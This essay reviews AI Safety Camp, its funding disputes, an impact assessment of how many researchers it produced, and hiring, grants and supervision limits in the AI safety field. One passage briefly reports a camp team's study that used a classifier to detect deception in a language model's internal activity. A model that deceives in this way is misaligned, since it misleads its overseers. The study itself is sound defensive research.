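Remmelt and Linsefors warned in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (January 2024) that they would not run a tenth edition without funding. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, replied that funders might have a good reason for refusing. He expected the best applicants to go to MATS and other more prestigious programmes. Among the papers the organisers listed, he found only two from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a workshop. He thought this was a poor rate for a programme whose latest completed edition had 52 participants.

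Linsefors replied that the list covered only direct outputs of camp projects, and that most of the value came from what participants learned and did later. Three months of part-time work is not much, especially when the team members have to get to know each other first. She also argued that anyone who thinks only programmes like MATS are worth running must believe both that only top talent matters and that these programmes never reject anyone worth accepting. She suspected the first belief was wrong and called the second "kind of insane".

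Ryan Kidd of MATS supported her second point in a separate discussion, saying that many of the people MATS rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers. So MATS turns away people worth helping. But this doesn't show that AISC helps them enough to justify its cost, which a funder needs to know.

Oliver Habryka evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants in AI safety. He was unexcited by almost all the research directions and thought the leads were much worse than in past years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few of them. His criticism applies particularly to the new format. When participants chose their own topics after joining, a funder could judge the camp mainly on its record. Under the new format, there were also named leads with written plans to assess.

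Linsefors deliberately filters projects lightly. She accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a coherent account of how it could reduce AI risk, and no large downside. She thinks the idea that solves alignment may well be one nobody has had yet, and that people will only find it if they can follow their own ideas. Kwa also doubted Remmelt's judgement of research because of another writer's work that Remmelt had shared. Linsefors answered that she and Remmelt accepted projects separately, and that most were hers.

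If the aim is for people to learn, a weak project may still be worthwhile, as it was for the economist with the auditing question. But a team that spends three months on a bad idea under an inexperienced lead might learn bad habits, and one participant told the organisers they regretted joining because they could have learned more elsewhere. By 2026 the organisers had moved a little towards their critics' position. In an appeal for money for a twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp promised to evaluate research assumptions more rigorously during the application process.

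The tenth edition produced mixed results, as one would expect from an approach of "let's try everything". One team tested whether a simple classifier could detect deception by reading a language model's internal activity. The classifier did about as well as another language model used as a judge, and the team submitted a workshop paper within about a month and a half. Another team found that its methods for limiting how hard an AI pursues an imperfect goal beat a standard method in two test settings. A third, with 23 listed members, had only preliminary results, and a fourth reported that one of its two lines of experiments on interpretability tools was inconclusive. These results come from the teams' own summaries, so an outside expert would have to read the work to judge its quality.

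### Counting new researchers

The organisers of AI Safety Camp paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 to assess the camp. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to estimate how many people became AI safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have. They looked up 101 participants from the fourth to sixth camps. Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before it, not counting camp projects and follow-up work. Removing people who already had relevant research experience left eight, or 7.9% of the 101.

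They also surveyed participants from all the camps and got 24 replies. Four people said that AISC had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, which is 17% of those who replied, but only 1.6% of all 249 participants if nobody else would have said the same. Holton and Yagudin estimated the share at 5–10%, with 70% confidence. Assuming 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000–300,000, they put the cost of a new researcher at roughly $12,000–30,000. At a rate of 1.6%, the cost would be about $37,000–190,000.

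With only eight cases out of 101, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The estimate also combines the success rate of older camps with the budget and size of newer ones. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate together. The assessors disclosed that two directors of Arb are former participants, but Sam Holton, who did the main analysis, investigated independently. He had expected to find almost no one whose career the camp had changed, and was surprised by how many he found.

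Gavin Leech, one of those directors, said the camp had mainly given him a "hero licence", meaning encouragement and less uncertainty. He guessed that this worked far better in person, so the effect may be weaker in the online camps. Kidd said several alumni of MATS had also told the program that AISC helped them learn to plan and lead projects, a benefit that the count leaves out. He thought the field was short of people who could do this.

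None of this shows what the participants would have done without the camp. They were already interested enough to apply, and Holton and Yagudin had to guess from career histories which of them would have entered the field anyway. The participants can't be sure either, since someone who says AISC was pivotal might have joined another programme six months later without it.

Comparing participants with rejected applicants, of whom the tenth edition had 228, would be misleading because research leads choose the people with the most relevant skills, who would probably have done better anyway. The organisers could avoid this bias by choosing at random among borderline applicants, if the leads agreed. Even then, a trial would need about 550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a success rate of 8% from one of 4%, and only 420 people applied to the tenth edition. A more common outcome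 would require fewer people. If the trial measured how many people were still working on AI safety a year later, and the true rates were 50% and 35%, about 170 people in each group would be enough.

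## Junior jobs, grants and how applicants are chosen

### Making a living from research

A newcomer who wants to keep doing research for years needs an income. One respondent to the 2021 survey wanted "decent pay, job security, and to see the results of my work". Linsefors replied that junior researchers don't usually get job security. She added that nobody could promise results either, because any project may turn out to be a dead end, and she told people who would be unhappy about that not to do research.

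In the same May 2021 replies, she added that internships were usually very competitive. Some company labs, such as DeepMind, had lower formal requirements for research engineers than for other research jobs, but those posts were very competitive too. Otherwise, a newcomer could do a PhD, ask the Long-Term Future Fund for a grant to do independent research, or work in a well-paid field and save money to later pay their own salary or another researcher's.

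How well saving works depends heavily on the salary, so it is a reasonable plan for a software engineer but a slow one for most other people. Someone who saves a fraction *s* of their take-home pay, and doesn't change how they live, can fund *s*/(1 − *s*) years of research for each year of work. Saving 40% for three years pays for two years of research, while saving 20% pays for nine months.

By December 2024, when Linsefors advised the physics student to keep their income, she thought funding was "pretty shit right now". She blamed short grants for much of the pressure to do the streetlight research the student feared. If a grant lasts six months and the next funder takes two months to decide, the researcher has four months to produce something worth showing. A salary from another job removes that deadline but leaves much less time for research.

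Money was probably less scarce by the spring of 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of posts and documents about hiring, cites an estimate that 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. Together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and they leave promising opportunities unfunded because they don't have time to consider them. The reviewer also expects far more money to arrive if Anthropic goes public.

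This may not help newcomers much, since an overstretched grantmaker has little time for a stranger's small application. The review also estimates that well over half of the philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which doesn't fund certain groups of projects. Linsefors had already said in about 2024 that having one dominant donor was unhealthy for the field. These figures don't include the share of individual applicants who get grants, so it still seems wise to have the grant before resigning from a job.

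### The warning about AI companies

In 2021 Linsefors mentioned DeepMind's engineering posts without objection, so the warning about capabilities labs on her page of links in December 2024 was a change of position. In a milder note further down the page, she writes that it is good that organisations doing both safety and capabilities work employ people who do valuable safety research, but that these organisations also speed up AI development and so leave less time to solve safety.

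She therefore objects mainly to what the rest of the company does. Someone could accept all of this and still apply if they thought their safety work would outweigh any help they gave the company. She doesn't explain in the note why that could never be true.

A newcomer who follows the warning may also give up fewer opportunities than the number of advertised jobs suggests. MATS Research, which runs MATS, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It found that the leading companies mostly use their existing engineers to build safety measures into products, because the work takes years of software experience. Their research roles are more open to outsiders, particularly those with a speciality such as testing language models, so these are the jobs a newcomer would be giving up.

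### What a rejection means

Most newcomers will get some rejections, whichever route they take. In March 2023 Linsefors distinguished evaluative applications, where everyone who meets a fixed standard gets in, from competitive ones, where the number of places is more or less fixed. The result of a competitive application therefore depends mainly on who else applied.

Suppose 100 people apply and 50 of them are above the standard. An evaluative process that made no mistakes would accept all 50, and anyone rejected would know they had fallen short. If there are only 20 places and the organisers rank everyone perfectly, they accept 20 people who are above the standard and reject the other 30, so 37.5% of the 80 people rejected are good enough. If the organisers draw lots instead, the figure is about 50%, the same as among all the applicants.

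An applicant who knew only these numbers would start with a 50% chance of being above the standard. After a rejection, the chance would be between 37.5% and 50%, which is little reason to give up. If there were only 3 places, the chance after a rejection would be at least 48%. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships are similarly selective, accepting fewer than 3% of applicants.

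Linsefors's description of how evaluators work makes a competitive rejection look even less informative. In a competitive process, evaluators skim the list for top candidates and read only those applications carefully. Most applications just didn't stand out, though evaluators might also pass over someone because of a bad feeling they can't explain if there are plenty of similar candidates. In an evaluative process, she spends most of her time on the borderline cases and doesn't consider one finished until she knows why she is accepting or rejecting it.

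She therefore thinks evaluators should tell people exactly why they failed an evaluative application, which takes little extra work. After a competitive one, she would tell all applicants how strong the competition was and what it took to get in. The 2026 review also suggests telling people if they met the standard but there wasn't room. Rejected applicants would probably learn more from that than from a page of comments.

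Not every selective programme is competitive in Linsefors's sense, though. According to the same review, many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Their organisers are applying a standard, possibly a very high one, so a rejection means that someone judged the applicant to be below it. That judgement may be hasty, because some fellowships get thousands of applications per round. The 37.5% in the example doesn't apply to fellowships with unfilled places, and adding places wouldn't help unless they also lowered the standard.

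### More places or better selection

Linsefors likes evaluative applications so much that she has designed events around them. For one event she accepted the first 20 people who met a minimum standard. For another she avoided advertising too widely, so that she wouldn't have to reject anyone for lack of room. She knew she would probably miss some of the best applicants.

She thought that improving a competitive process made more work for everyone without increasing the number of people accepted. In the example, the usual ranking fills 20 places with 15 people above the standard and 5 below it. A perfect ranking would replace those 5 but still accept only 20 people. With 50 places and the same perfect ranking, everyone above the standard would get in. She wanted larger conferences, many more online events, and grant programmes that gave smaller amounts to more people.

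The example favours her view because it treats everyone above the standard as equally good. If a few applicants would achieve many times as much as the others, finding them could be worth more than adding 30 places. She also made an exception for jobs, where she thought most organisations should hire carefully even if they turned good candidates away.

Linsefors claimed that nobody is good at selecting applicants and that trying too hard to refine the process is "hubris". Joseph Lemien, who had recently started learning about organisational psychology, disagreed. He thought organisers should decide what they are looking for, find out which traits predict it, and measure those traits. Linsefors replied within hours that she had claimed too much. She said good evaluation is sometimes possible when hiring for a specific role, but she had been thinking of research programmes and grants. She also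 added a note to the post saying that, on reflection, her paragraph about selection overstated her view, and that she didn't yet know what her view was.

Lemien suggested following a large group of AISC participants for some years and comparing their applications with what they went on to do. This would be worth trying, but the organisers would see results only for people they had accepted. If they had rejected nearly everyone without programming experience, for instance, they could learn little about whether such experience matters.

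The review gives Linsefors some support, since it says that even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with job performance. A correlation of 0.5, for example, would account for a quarter of the variation in performance. That is useful to an employer, who could still misjudge many individual candidates.

If a smaller grant is also shorter, it increases the pressure for quick results that Linsefors complained about in 2024. It could last as long if the researcher lived somewhere cheaper, since $30,000 lasts six months at $5,000 a month but fifteen months at $2,000. Grantmakers would also have to read more applications carefully, and by 2026 the field was already short of their time.

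### Contacts and access to grants

When an organiser advertises an event narrowly, few people get rejected, but people outside the organiser's network may never hear of it. Linsefors has been an outsider herself, and she credits her own grant to guidance from someone she got to know only after moving to London.

In a comment from about 2025, Linsefors said that people with contacts tend to know how grantmakers evaluate applications, what they like, and which doubts would change their minds. Some of this stays private so that applicants can't exploit it. An applicant with 500 words can't explain everything, so they have to guess what the reader already accepts. Linsefors had read about applicants who spent nearly all their space on why a problem was bad, such as five paragraphs on depression followed by a sentence or two on their solution. She was pretty sure she had made a similar mistake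 at a more advanced level. A contact can therefore make a big difference to an application even without favouring the applicant.

*You can't join the secret inner circle of cool effective altruists* is more optimistic. The writer, who is close to the Bay Area community, has found that managers in effective altruist organisations hire whoever they think can do the work, often after a work trial that is graded blind. The writer advises readers to do some research, publish it, and stop worrying about parties. But the essay is mainly about jobs, and a work trial gives a stranger a much better chance to show their ability than a 500-word form does. The writer also accepts that some organisations fill sensitive posts through their networks, because a CV can't show whether someone is reliable.

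Older evidence suggests that grants depended on contacts. *EA is too reliant on personal connections*, from around 2022, quotes Open Philanthropy as expecting to find most opportunities "via proactive searching and networking". By December 2024, Linsefors listed Open Philanthropy's funding for career development and transitions among the grants on her page, so individuals had at least one more place to look.

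Contacts still mattered for jobs in late 2025. MATS Research found that employers trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong reference from a colleague whose judgement they knew, more than credentials, interviews or publications. One researcher who has seen a newcomer's work closely therefore probably helps them more than many acquaintances would.

### When supervisors are scarce

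In her 2023 post, Linsefors treats a shortage of places as the main problem for newcomers. More recent evidence suggests that the field's growth is limited more by a shortage of senior people to supervise them. The organisations in the MATS interviews had plenty of promising junior candidates but too few senior researchers, each of whom can guide only a limited number of juniors well. Employers therefore mostly hired people who needed little supervision. Some larger organisations could have taken more people but had internal limits on hiring.

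John Teichman, who conducted and analysed the interviews, presents the results as impressions rather than a quantitative study. MATS Research chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and it has a stake in the conclusion that fellowships are an important route to jobs.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches much the same view of technical research, but it relies heavily on MATS publications, including these interviews, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The reviewer, who had been in the field for only four months, collected material in late April 2026 from roughly the previous three years and held a few interviews about operations work. The figures on fellowship selection come from the reviewer's own unpublished research.

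The 38 leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey also said the hardest people to hire were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Several said that someone talented, or with one to three years of relevant experience, might need only a BlueDot course or a fellowship before being hired. But they excluded technical research, so this doesn't apply to most of the people Linsefors advises. The newsletter that reported the results didn't give the exact questions or the number of people who gave each answer.

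If the main shortage is of supervisors, adding places for juniors could simply make them wait at a later stage. The reviewer expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but it is one of the most prestigious programmes, and people leaving the others may do worse. Those who can't find a supervised job will apply for the same grants as before.

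In early 2024, Linsefors discussed what limits the number of new researchers with Ryan Kidd of MATS. He thought training and mentorship were more of a limit than money. She wasn't so sure, but argued that if he was right, funders should give more to both MATS and AISC. This makes sense if the programmes produce supervisors as well as juniors. Suppose each supervisor trains four people over three years, and one of the four then becomes a supervisor. If no one leaves, the number of supervisors doubles every three years. If none of the four becomes a supervisor, the field can train only the same number of people in the next three years.

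AISC adds places by accepting less experienced research leads, some of whom learn to supervise as they go. Linsefors guessed that MATS cost around $50,000 per participant, against $600 to $3,000 for AISC, so one place at MATS would cost as much as 17 to 83 places at AISC. The places aren't equivalent, because MATS provides an experienced mentor and a stipend. But when Remmelt and Linsefors appealed for money in January 2024, a former participant replied that a larger AISC could do for others what the sixth camp had done for them, and could reach far more people than any program built like MATS.

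So more places can help if they come with new supervisors or need little supervision. The reviewer thinks research managers are particularly hard to find and points out that they don't have to be great researchers. Training more managers might help newcomers more than another fellowship with the same few mentors.

### The effect of automation on junior work

AI is also changing what employers want from juniors. Teichman's interviewees said experienced engineers notice and correct bad design in AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it and build something others have to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. This makes the engineering posts that Linsefors mentioned in 2021 a less promising way into the field.

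Her advice from that year to develop your own research ideas may hold up better. In late 2025, MATS Research found that employers still mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on someone else's agenda, so she overgeneralised when she treated having your own ideas as the key to getting a job. But most of the technical organisations expected people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. Teichman said he hadn't formally checked how accurate the forecasts in MATS's 2024 report had been.

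Newcomers who can't get a junior position have to develop this judgement elsewhere and show employers that they have it. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey strongly recommended publishing projects. Some of the employers Teichman interviewed found three-month fellowships too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. A project that a newcomer chose and finished alone is better evidence of independence, though it comes without a reference from a known researcher.

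It also has to be right. The economist with the question about auditing could now ask an AI agent to program her experiment. She would still need to notice if the agent let the simulated worker see which pieces of work the employer would check, because her formula assumes the worker can't tell.
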